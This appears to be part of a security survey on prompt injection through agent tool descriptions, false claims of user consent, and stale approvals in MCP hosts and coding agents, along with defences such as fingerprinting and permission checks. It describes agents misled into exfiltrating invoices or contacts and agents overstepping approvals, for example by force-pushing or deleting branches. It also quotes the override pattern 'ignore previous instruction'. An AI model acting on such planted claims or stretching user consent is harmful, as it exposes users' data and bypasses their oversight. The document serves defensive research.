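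Wording that fails in one place may also work in another. Wang and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, these attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases, while attacks written for tool descriptions succeeded in 41.8%. Testing only the older attacks would have made the model seem safe.

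*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found similar variation in a direct test of consent. Notes on web pages led browser agents to approve access that the user's task never mentioned. Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the approval in all 30 runs of one experiment, even when the consent page asked for a review first. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku 4.5, none of 10 with GPT-5.4 and 2 of 3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The samples are small and the notes differed in both wording and placement, but a test that used only the second note would have made GPT-5.4 look immune and Haiku 4.5 look much safer than it was.

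## What deployed systems show about approvals that outlast what was approved

An agent can exceed a user's permission even when nobody makes a false claim about it. In several widely used products, a user approved a server, a folder or a command, but the host kept applying that approval after the approved item had changed, or applied it to actions it had never covered. A host that checks its own records instead of trusting a supplier's word can still make this mistake if the records don't show exactly what the user approved.

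### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call one form of this problem "time of check to time of use". The security firm Mindgard explains in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that a program with this flaw checks something once and uses it later without checking again, although it may have changed in between. In an agent's host, the check is the user's approval of a server, and the use is the host loading that server's tools in every later session.

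Suppose a user connects the scheduling tool from the earlier example on Monday, when its description contains only notes about date formats. On Thursday the supplier adds a false statement that she agreed to share her address book. The host's settings still list the server as approved, so the host loads the new description without asking her. She approved the server on Monday, but the description did not mention her contacts then. If the host stored only the server's name, it cannot compare Thursday's description with Monday's.

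MCP allows such changes because honest suppliers need to add tools and correct their descriptions. A server can notify a host that its tools have changed, and Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code then refreshes them automatically. Li and Gao (2025) examined four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* and found that they fetched updated descriptions without validating them. One common way of starting a server downloads its newest version each time, so the code can change along with the description.

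A server's supplier can also change after users approve it. Many public registries hold only links to servers that developers keep on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts and 304 whose owners had renamed theirs. In either case, an attacker could register the old name and put a different server at the address that users had already approved. Li and Gao do not report that anyone had done this.

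### An altered invoice tool

Microsoft (2026) describes how a changed tool description could affect a company that uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents. In the scenario, a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can read the company's list of approved suppliers, use email and call an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

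A developer later updates the server. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but its full description now includes an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and include the summary in its next call. This is presented as a requirement for detecting fraud. If the company's configuration does not require new approval when a description changes, the new text takes effect immediately.

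An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary with the bank-details request. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker. Microsoft points out that each step looks legitimate by itself, because the company approved the tool, the analyst is allowed to read the invoices, and the outside server is on the list of permitted destinations.

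In this scenario, the service owner approved the agent's use of a tool for checking bank details, and the analyst asked about one supplier. Neither agreed to send thirty invoices to an outside company, but the host had no record precise enough to distinguish this from what they had approved, and the result was capability escalation.

The scenario resembles a claimed approval in how the false statement is delivered, since it is in a tool description and arrives after the approval. But the statement concerns fraud checks, not the user's consent. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it gives no count and no details of any affected organisation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft built the invoice example to show the pattern, not to describe a named victim.

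### Trusted folders and approved names

The best-documented cases come from coding agents, which read configuration files in a project's folder. One of these files lists the MCP servers the project uses and, for servers that run on the user's machine, the command that starts each one. Anyone who can change that file can change which program the agent starts.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), by the security researcher Kev Breen, describes what happens when a project's server configuration changes after the user has trusted the folder. A developer opens a project in Claude Code for the first time and accepts a dialog asking whether to trust the folder. Months later, a stranger submits a pull request (a proposed change to the project) that adds a new server configuration. When the developer switches to that version of the code to review it and opens Claude Code, the program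 starts the listed server to find out what tools it offers. This runs the stranger's command with the developer's privileges. Breen reports that this happened before he typed anything, and even when he had not signed in.

Anthropic replied that this behaviour was intended. In its view, trusting a folder also covers configuration and other content added later, including other branches (separate versions of the code). It compared this with the Workspace Trust feature of the code editor VS Code, which does not ask again after such changes. The dialog is not meant to protect against malicious changes to a repository that the user already trusts.

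Breen agrees that the software is designed this way but argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every change that anyone proposes to it. Anthropic takes the user's approval to cover the folder indefinitely, whatever it later contains, while Breen takes it to cover the contents at the time of the dialog. A survey of what users think they are agreeing to could help settle the disagreement, but neither side cites one.

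It is less clear how many approval prompts the user sees. Anthropic's documentation says that servers in a project's configuration have their own prompt in addition to the folder dialog. Breen describes no such prompt, and Adversa AI, another security firm, reports that servers start after the folder dialog with no further prompt. These accounts may differ because of versions or settings, since users can approve all of a project's servers at once.

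Even a separate prompt for each server may not help if the host doesn't record enough of what the user approved. *MCP Config Swap* describes a test in which Belt approved a harmless server called "helper" in Claude Code. The prompt showed him the command that would start the server, but the host saved only the server's name. When he kept the name and replaced the command, the new program ran in the next session without another prompt. Anthropic closed this report too, arguing that a user who trusts a project trusts the continuing integrity of its files.

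Belt's test is the clearest example of the gap between check and use, because the user saw the exact command and the host then discarded it. A prompt that displays a command suggests that the user is approving that command, so it is harder to argue here that the user gave a broad approval from the start, as one could in Breen's case.

Mindgard reported similar behaviour in three coding agents in February 2026, and all three companies declined to treat it as a security flaw. The table shows how Mindgard compares them with two other products.

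| Product | New approval when a project's server configuration changes? | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | Closed the report as informative |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | No | Closed the report as informational |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No | Intended behaviour, will not fix |
| Cursor | Yes, since a fix in 2025 | Treated the old behaviour as a flaw |
| VS Code (Microsoft) | Yes | Documents the new approval as a feature |

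VS Code therefore only partly supports Anthropic's argument. Its folder trust persists through later changes, as Anthropic says, but VS Code separately prompts the user about an MCP server whose configuration has changed.

OpenAI argued that asking again after every change could tire users with approval requests, and that several tools on the same machine might all ask about the same change. Mindgard replies that server configurations rarely change, so most users would seldom see the extra prompt. This seems plausible for a settled project, but Mindgard gives no measurements. Breen, who favours asking again, concedes that some users would approve the change without reading it.

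Anthropic instead expects developers to catch malicious changes through ordinary code review. In Breen's example, however, the developer opened the agent to review the change, and the command ran before the review. Review works better when a change must be merged before others receive it, although Mindgard argues that a reviewer could easily miss one altered word among forty files.

Project files can also affect permissions directly. Mindgard lists pre-approved tools among the settings that coding agents load from a project, and reports that Codex's project configuration can influence when it asks for approval. A contributor could write a setting that the host treats as the user's choice. This closely resembles a claimed approval, except that the host applies the false permission without needing a model to accept it.

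Anthropic did fix a related problem in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub projects. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the action loaded a pull request's configuration and enabled every server in it. An attacker could submit a malicious configuration and wait for a privileged user or an automatic trigger to run the action. The attacker's server could then steal passwords and keys available to that job.

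The flaw, CVE-2026-47751, has a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, version 1.0.74 fixed it by restoring the configuration from the branch that the pull request would change, so the action now uses settings the project had already accepted. Glexia's copy of the record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 18 July 2026, that lists exploitation as "none".

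Anthropic's two decisions may be consistent. In Breen's case the user had at least answered a question about the folder, whereas Claude Code Action enabled the servers without asking anyone to review them. But the fix shows that a program can work on a stranger's code without accepting the stranger's configuration. The same rule in the desktop version would stop the attack Breen describes, though not a malicious change that the project had already merged.

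These cases show how hosts store and apply consent, but not how a model responds to a claim of consent, because the commands run before the model reads anything. The cases also involve changes to configuration files rather than to tool descriptions. A supplier that runs its own server can rewrite a description without touching any file on the user's machine, so an approval prompt triggered by changed configuration would not appear in Microsoft's scenario. The host would also need to detect changes in the description itself, for instance by comparing it with a fingerprint of the approved text.

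### Real consent applied to the wrong action

An approval can also be read too broadly, even when nothing has changed. Anthropic has published figures on this from Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow many of the agent's actions.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model, the classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host removes the agent's messages and tool results, partly because a claim by the agent that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier might mislead the classifier. The classifier's instructions also set a strict standard for consent. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

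Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions by agents that went beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused these actions at the time or someone had flagged them afterwards. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from one company's staff, so they may not represent other users.

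In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier counted this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. According to Anthropic, the classifier found "approval-shaped evidence" but did not check whether it covered the action's full effects.

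These are stretched approvals, since the user had said something relevant. Removing the agent's messages keeps out approvals that the agent invents, but the classifier can still misread the user's own words. This error can happen without an attacker. A supplier's false claim could make it more likely by giving the agent a reason to attempt the action, even though the classifier would probably never see the claim.

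The classifier has a second stage that reasons about blocked actions, but this did not solve the problem. The fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The second stage, which can release blocked actions, reduced the wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The additional misses must be overreaching actions that the first stage had stopped and the second released. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

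Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. The company presents auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts, but acknowledges that it may be worse for those who review every action carefully.

### Permissions that users store

Probably few users review every action carefully. Anthropic reported in the same account that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97% and suggested that approval can become habitual. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high rate does not prove that users are careless. But when users approve almost every prompt, an approval is weak evidence that they considered the particular action.

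A standing permission may be much broader than the action that led to it. The security company UpGuard explains that Claude Code may offer to allow a command with any inputs, such as running any Python script or retrieving any web address. A user who wanted to run one script can therefore end up giving an approval that outlasts it and covers any other Python script, even if nobody changes the script or deceives the user.

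UpGuard analysed stored permissions in 18,470 Claude configuration files that it found in public GitHub repositories. Such files are easy to find, but this count does not measure the share of users who store permissions. Developers do not normally publish their local settings, so those who did may differ from the rest, and one person can publish several files.

In its account of auto mode, Anthropic says that many users set up broad permission rules for convenience, but it gives no figure. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code drops rules known to allow arbitrary code, such as unrestricted use of the command line, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. It keeps narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic treats some stored permissions as too broad to rely on once the user is no longer reviewing each action, although it acknowledges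 that its list of these permissions is incomplete.

The four hosts that Li and Gao examined also let users grant standing permission, either for every connected server or for selected tools. If a user grants it to a tool whose description is harmless, the host may not prompt them when a later version of that description leads the agent to send extra data.

### Suspicious descriptions in public registries

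The cases so far show what can happen to an approved tool, but not how many suppliers publish misleading descriptions. Li and Gao collected data on 67,057 servers from six public registries in June and July 2025, then built a program, MCPInspect, to examine the code and descriptions of servers from four of those registries.

The program flagged 18 servers with suspicious descriptions: nine on MCP Store, six on mcp.so, two on MCP Market and one on Pulse MCP. Four of the six on mcp.so were demonstrations of attacks. The other two had descriptions instructing the agent to use another tool by name, so the host can call the wrong tool if two servers offer tools with the same name. One of them listed a user's emails and included an instruction to mark each email as handled afterwards, which looks more like careless design than an attempt to steal anything.

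The paper's percentages imply that MCPInspect extracted tools from 8,484 servers on mcp.so, so the six it flagged are about one in 1,400. This is some evidence that openly suspicious descriptions were rare in that registry in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about false claims of consent, because the program searched for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that demand the model's attention, and a calm statement that the user agreed to share her contacts would contain neither.

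Li and Gao examined published code at one point in time, so the survey could also miss descriptions that changed later or that a remote server sent only to some users. Their program could not extract every tool. Some links led to the same repository, so the total of 18 may include duplicates. A registry count gives a rarely used server the same weight as one with thousands of users.

There appears to be no confirmed public report of harm caused by a tool description's false claim of consent. The closest reports involve changed commands, misread instructions or descriptions that used other pretexts. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, because such an incident would be hard to recognise. In Microsoft's scenario, the analyst receives a normal answer, and default settings may produce no alert. An investigator who later found the disclosure would also need the version of the description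 that the agent read, which the supplier might have since replaced.

Breen and Belt showed that, in the versions they tested, an old approval can let a new program run. Their demonstrations do not measure how often this happens, because the researchers arranged the changes themselves and reported the ones that worked. Estimating the frequency would require hosts to keep each version of a tool's description and the calls that followed it, and someone to compare those calls with what users had permitted.

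## Defences that inspect, fix or rewrite the description

A false claim of consent in a tool's description is text, so a host can try to deal with it before the model reads it. The host can scan the description for signs of an attack, ask the user again whenever the description changes, check the supplier's signature, or replace the description with one generated from the tool's code. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on other kinds of poisoned description, so each method's design is the best guide to how it would handle a false claim of consent.

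### Scanning for suspicious text

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test the checks they recommend to framework developers. When the host registers a tool, the scanner checks its description for an instruction pattern (such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded text, or more than 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

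| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The instruction check made every detection. The encoding check found nothing because the encoded attacks used a simple letter-substitution cipher, which it did not cover. Of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, some placed their text outside the description, which this scanner does not check. Others were written in another language, used invisible characters or were phrased as policy statements. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that sensibly directed the model to another tool on the same server.

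A false-alarm rate of 7.2% is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 tools have poisoned descriptions. The scanner would catch about 44 of them and flag about 713 of the 9,900 harmless tools, so only one warning in 17 would be real.

An off-the-shelf scanner, Cisco's mcp-scanner, did worse in a separate test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports its results on 1,907 agent sessions, some of them with tampered MCP servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the attacks and 16.3% of the sessions counted as harmless, so its warnings did essentially nothing to distinguish the two. It missed reworded instructions. It also missed attacks that changed only the server's code, which no scanner of descriptions could have caught. The test used only the scanner's fixed text patterns, without its optional language-model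 analysis.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for patterns that match known tricks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide an action from the user or read a file of passwords. None of those describes a claim of consent. A plain statement that the user has agreed to something would probably pass all of these pattern checks, because it can be one short sentence with no command, address or encoding.

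A developer could add a pattern for words such as "agreed" and "consent", but honest suppliers use them too. For example, a payment tool's description might tell the agent to call the tool only after the user has agreed to the amount. Kraishan had to write exceptions for a similar reason, because a description that warns a model not to treat certain text as an instruction looks much like an attack. The pattern might still raise few false alarms. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that only 7.00% of 1,856 MCP tools had any security information in their descriptions, and mentions of consent are presumably rarer still.

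A scanner that uses a language model could recognise a claim of consent in any wording, but it could also raise false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports a comparison in which the language-model judge in a Cisco product labelled legitimately powerful tools as unsafe because it relied on their descriptions and not their code. That comparison concerned flaws in server code, so it does not show how well such a judge would find false claims about users.

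Better analysis of a description's wording would not show whether the user agreed, because the description is normally the same for every user. At most, a scanner can usefully find every claim of consent, true or false, so that the host can remove it or look for a record of the user's decision.

### Fingerprinting the approved version

Fingerprinting detects changes to a tool's description without judging the text. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its description and input schema. At each later connection, the host computes the hash again and, if it has changed, withholds the tool until the user approves the new version. Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend fingerprinting but did not test it.

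This would have helped in the earlier example, where the user approved the scheduling tool on Monday and the supplier added the false claim on Thursday. The host would have detected the change, whatever the wording, before the model read the new text. The same applies to Microsoft's scenario of the altered invoice tool.

The user then has to decide whether the change matters, and changes are common. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP server packages. A host that asked the user again whenever an existing tool's definition changed would have needed 2,004 approvals, 807 of them for changes to only the description or title. Of the 2,004, 1,895 were for popular third-party servers, an average of about eight per new release. A host could show all the changes in a release together, limiting prompts to one per release, but a user who sees eight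 changes at once may well approve them without reading.

Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that requires new approval only when a tool's input schema lets the agent supply something it could not supply before, or when the check cannot rule this out. In one real case, a new release of a tool that runs commands let the agent choose which command interpreter to use. The rule required 645 approvals on the same releases, about a third as many as full fingerprinting.

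Much of the reduction in prompts comes from ignoring changes to descriptions, so the rule would not stop a newly added claim of consent. The host would ask the user if the scheduling tool gained an optional input for contacts, but if that input had been there from the start and only the description changed, the host would load the false claim without asking. Ameur and colleagues say that their rule does not cover attacks through descriptions.

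Hosts and scanners currently offer little of either protection. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products and found none that clearly asked for new approval when a tool's input schema became broader, though they could not tell how two of the products behaved. VS Code asked again when a server's configuration changed, but it kept its approvals for a tool as long as the tool's identifier stayed the same. One scanner, mcp-scan, fingerprinted the description but not the schema.

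The public registry cannot supply the missing fingerprints. Kraishan collected 72,606 version records from it in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry does not store them. A host application must therefore keep its own copy of a tool's text to detect changes. The registry does store a general description of each server, the software packages it uses and its network address. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and 370 had moved to a different network host under the same name. Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance.

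A host's own copy starts as the description the supplier first sent. If that description contained a false claim of consent, the fingerprint will match every time, and the host will treat the claim as part of the approved version, although the user agreed only to install the tool.

### Signed definitions

A fingerprint shows that a description has changed but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures to MCP to identify the author.

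The supplier creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to sign the tool's whole definition, including its name, description, input schema, version number and required permissions. Before showing the tool to the user or the model, the host uses the public key to confirm that the supplier signed this exact text. The host can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.

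The host then compares the definition with the one the user last approved. If the hash has changed but the version number hasn't, the host records possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. A newer version also needs approval. If the supplier presents an older version, the host allows or rejects it according to its own policy. After approval, the host stores the new version number, hash and permissions. In a variant, suppliers also use OAuth, a common standard for granting access between services, so that an outside identity service vouches for each tool and version.

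Bhatt and colleagues argue that this counters tool poisoning, but they define the term more narrowly than Invariant Labs did. In their main example, an attacker copies the name, description and claimed maker of a trusted document scanner. A signature stops this because the attacker lacks the real maker's private key. It does not stop a supplier from signing a false statement with its own key, so under ETDI the user would know which company made the statement but not whether it was true. The paper notes that a tool's description can call it "secure" or "official" with no way to check the claim.

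The list of permissions might not expose a false claim of consent either. In the calendar example, the agent fetched the address book with a different tool. The scheduling tool's supplier could therefore truthfully declare that its tool needs no access to contacts, while falsely stating in the tool's description that the user had agreed to share them.

*ETDI* is also somewhat unclear about which changes would lead to a prompt. Its design principles require a new signed version after any change to the definition, but its security analysis mentions only changes to security-relevant parts, such as permissions and the input schema. A host that followed only the narrower rule could accept a rewritten description without asking the user. Bhatt and colleagues provide prototype code and a security analysis, but do not measure how the system performs against attacks.

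Signatures could still help after something goes wrong. If a host keeps each signed definition, an investigator can show which supplier wrote a false claim of consent, and the supplier cannot easily blame someone else or quietly replace the text. That might deter companies with a reputation to protect. It would matter less to an attacker who can publish under a new name, unless the host accepts signatures only from suppliers it already knows.

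### Descriptions generated from the tool's code

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that discards the supplier's description. The system reads the tool's source code and writes a new description for the agent to use.

In the first stage, the system finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and traces the other code that function uses. Many servers share code between tools, so a language model then removes the parts this tool can never reach. In the second stage, the system deletes all comments, which a supplier could fill with misleading text. It also cuts function and variable names to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them. A language model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema.

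The third stage checks the new description by running the tool. The system turns the description's statements into small tasks, has an agent carry them out, and asks a language model to judge from the logs whether each statement was correct. In one case, the generated description of a spreadsheet tool wrongly stated that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description. The system leaves out statements that it cannot test by running the tool.

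Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, using 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the suppliers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones. The comparison may slightly favour the generated descriptions, because half of the tasks came from them. Still, the result suggests that agents can do without the supplier's text. With the cheapest of three commercial models, generating a description cost an average of $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds. A host would need to do this only when the user installs or updates a tool.

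The researchers also collected seven published poisoned tools, including two that biased the model without an obviously malicious instruction. None of the generated descriptions contained the harmful instructions or misleading terms. The researchers compared only the texts and did not measure what an agent would do with them.

In a further test, a language model played an attacker who could rename functions and variables to make a tool sound better than an otherwise equal competitor. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Ye and colleagues found no upward trend and conclude that the system resists such attacks. Even without a trend, though, an attacker could publish the version from the best round. Without repeating that round, it is unclear whether 67.4% reflects a real advantage or chance.

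TRUSTDESC would probably remove a false claim of consent from a description. The supplier's sentence never reaches the agent, nothing in the code would lead the system to write a similar one, and the third stage drops statements that it cannot test. Of the four methods, only this one is likely to remove a quietly worded claim that was present from the start.

TRUSTDESC needs a tool's source code, so it cannot handle tools that run on the supplier's own computers. Ye and colleagues dropped eight of the 20 servers they sampled because the servers were remote or required paid accounts. They also assume that the code is not openly malicious. A tool that passed every test could still return a false claim of consent in its results, which TRUSTDESC does not rewrite.

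The system also cannot tell the agent what the user agreed to. A tool's code can reveal facts that its supplier never mentioned. For example, the spreadsheet tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, and only the generated description included this. Code for a setup screen may even show that the tool asks users for access to their contacts. But the code is the same for every user, so it cannot show how a particular user answered.

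### Tools offered by websites

A browser agent may find tools on a page that the user has never visited, so the host has no earlier version of their descriptions to compare with the current one. Google's Chrome team covers this case in its guidance on WebMCP, an experimental feature that lets websites offer tools to browser agents. The team warns agent developers that a site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description, and that no one can "guarantee safety inside the model itself", because models are probabilistic (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

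The guidance recommends scanning descriptions for injected instructions before the agent runs any tool. It also recommends "spotlighting", which means marking untrusted text and telling the model to treat it as data. A developer can put the text between special tags, but an attacker may be able to imitate them. The developer can instead encode the text so that nothing in it looks like a tag, but this uses about a third more of the model's context. However, the guidance's examples of untrusted text are mainly tool outputs, and its sample instruction to the model covers only data that a tool returns. A developer who marked descriptions in the same way would also have to tell the model to doubt claims of consent, as Han's note about unverified records did, because such claims are already phrased as data rather than as instructions.

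Other advice limits the damage without requiring the agent to judge the text. Agents should deal only with websites relevant to the task and ask the user to confirm actions. They should also assume that a tool can change something unless its description or annotations clearly say it can't. This exception has the same weakness as MCP's annotations, because the website writes both the description and the annotations. In a companion page for website developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) also asks sites to label tools that make purchases or other significant changes so that the browser can request confirmation, but a dishonest site can leave the label off.

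Google's companion page suggests limiting each tool description to 500 characters. This leaves less room for elaborate attacks, but a false claim of consent would still fit easily. The page also describes consent management across parties as an ongoing discussion.

### What an accurate description leaves open

The methods differ most in how they treat a claim that was false from the beginning. In the table, the claim is a plain sentence that contains no instruction.

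| Defence | Claim added after approval | Claim present from the first day | Can cover remote tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for known patterns | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Yes |
| Fingerprinting the full definition | Asks the user again | Accepts it | Yes |
| Signed and versioned definitions | Asks the user again | Accepts it if the signature is valid | Yes |
| Description generated from code | Probably removes it | Probably removes it | No |

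A host could sensibly combine these defences, for example by generating descriptions where it has the code and fingerprinting the rest. This would make it harder for a supplier to add a false claim unnoticed, and would also help against poisoned descriptions unrelated to consent.

Even when a tool's description is accurate, an agent can make a call that the user never permitted. If TRUSTDESC could process the scheduling tool, it would delete the false claim and correctly report that the tool accepts an optional list of contacts. An agent might still fill in that list, either because it supplies unnecessary inputs, as agents did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, or because it misreads the user's request as permission. To prevent this unauthorised disclosure, the host would have to compare the contents of the call with what the user had agreed to share.

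Existing defences focus less on that comparison. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts academic and commercial defences for MCP by the part of the system that applies them. It finds that most protection is concentrated on tools and that gaps persist in the host, even though the host is the last program that can stop a call before it runs.

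## Checking permission at the point of action

To ensure that a call matches what the user agreed to, a host must record the user's permissions and check the call against them just before it runs. The call may run only if a recorded permission came from the user, covers the call's action and object, has its conditions met and has not expired.

In symbols, let *G* be the set of recorded grants. A call that performs action *a* on object *o* at time *t* may run only if *G* contains a grant *g* for which

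issuer(*g*) = the user, *a* ∈ actions(*g*), *o* ∈ objects(*g*), conditions(*g*) hold, and *t* < expiry(*g*).

A single grant has to pass every part of the test. Otherwise the host could take the action from one grant and the object from another. If the user had let the agent read her calendar and share a photo, the host could wrongly conclude that the agent may share her calendar.

Only a trusted interface may add a grant to *G*. This means a part of the host that neither the model nor a supplier can operate, such as a settings page or an approval dialog that the host draws itself. The test does not use tool descriptions, tool results or the agent's own notes. A supplier's false claim that the user agreed may still lead the agent to attempt a call, but the host will find no grant for it.

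Missing records are also easier to handle before an action than after it. In Zhao's hypothetical example, one email was sent during an hour for which the authorization server had lost its log, so an auditor could not tell whether anyone had approved it. A host that found no record before sending would treat the email as unapproved and ask for approval. One of Zhao's suggestions is that the firm's mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything.

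*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies much the same rule to coding agents, in a design called CapScope. Each permission pairs a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) with a test on the call's inputs. For example, a permission to write might require the file to be inside the project folder. Before applying the test, the host works out which file a path leads to, so that a link inside the folder cannot be used to reach a file outside it. The host holds the permissions throughout a session and never queries the model about where a request came from.

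### Three calls in the calendar example

In the earlier example, the user let her assistant read her calendar to find a free hour with Dana. The rule leads to a different result for each of three calls the assistant might make.

| Call | Is there a matching grant? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's calendar | Yes, until the assistant has found the hour | Run it |
| Send Dana the proposed time | No, the grant covers reading only | Ask the user |
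| Upload the address book to the scheduling company | No, the grant covers neither the action nor the object | Ask the user or refuse |

The rule requires a prompt before the assistant messages Dana, which may seem fussy because most people who want to meet a colleague would be happy for the assistant to propose a time. If the user had asked the assistant to find a time and send it to Dana, that request would have covered the message and the host would not need to ask.

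To stop the upload, the host has to check the call's inputs as well as the tool's name. The agent may have a good reason to call the scheduling tool, and only the optional list of contacts makes the call disclose her address book. The supplier's claim that she agreed at setup can prompt the host to search its records, but it finds no record of her agreement. If the host then asks her, it can show her that several hundred contacts would go to an outside company.

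The rule does not determine what a loosely worded request permits, such as whether a request to arrange a meeting with Dana also allows the agent to look up her entry in the address book. Someone or something has to translate the user's request into a grant of permission before the host can check a tool call against it.

### Turning a request into rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this translation. Its system, also called Progent, sits between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the inputs, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

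In a worked example of Progent, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first set of rules only lets the agent search for that email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to her Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up her Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why.

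The model that updates the rules also reads the planted instruction, so it might propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new rules. It applies the new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones did not; otherwise, someone has to approve the change first.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and only 6% of rule updates needed approval. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents remained about as useful on both. The attacks they describe use instructions planted in the data that tools return, not claims of consent in tool descriptions, so the results are indirect evidence about such claims. The mechanism should work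 against those claims too, because the check on a call doesn't depend on the wording that led the agent to make it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that rules written by a model are safe only if the model ignores malicious instructions in tool results. The solver partly addresses this objection, because a model that follows such instructions still needs approval to widen the rules. But Progent also has a setting that approves every such change automatically, which would remove this protection.

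The first set of rules is a further weak point, since there are no earlier rules to compare it with. The model that writes the rules needs a list of the available tools. If that list includes the suppliers' descriptions, a false claim of consent could lead the model to allow the upload from the start. A host could reduce this risk by giving the model only the tools' names and inputs, or by asking the user to confirm any rule in the first set that would allow her data to be sent to someone new.

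### Following data from one call to the next

Even good rules for individual tool calls can allow a harmful sequence of calls. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps send confidential salaries to people who should not see them. To prevent this, the host has to keep track of where data came from.

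CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by separating the plan from the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts the values the plan needs, but it cannot send instructions back to the planner. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

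*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits outgoing email cannot stop an agent from putting private data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can deny that message based on where its contents came from. The paper also notes that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that several features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

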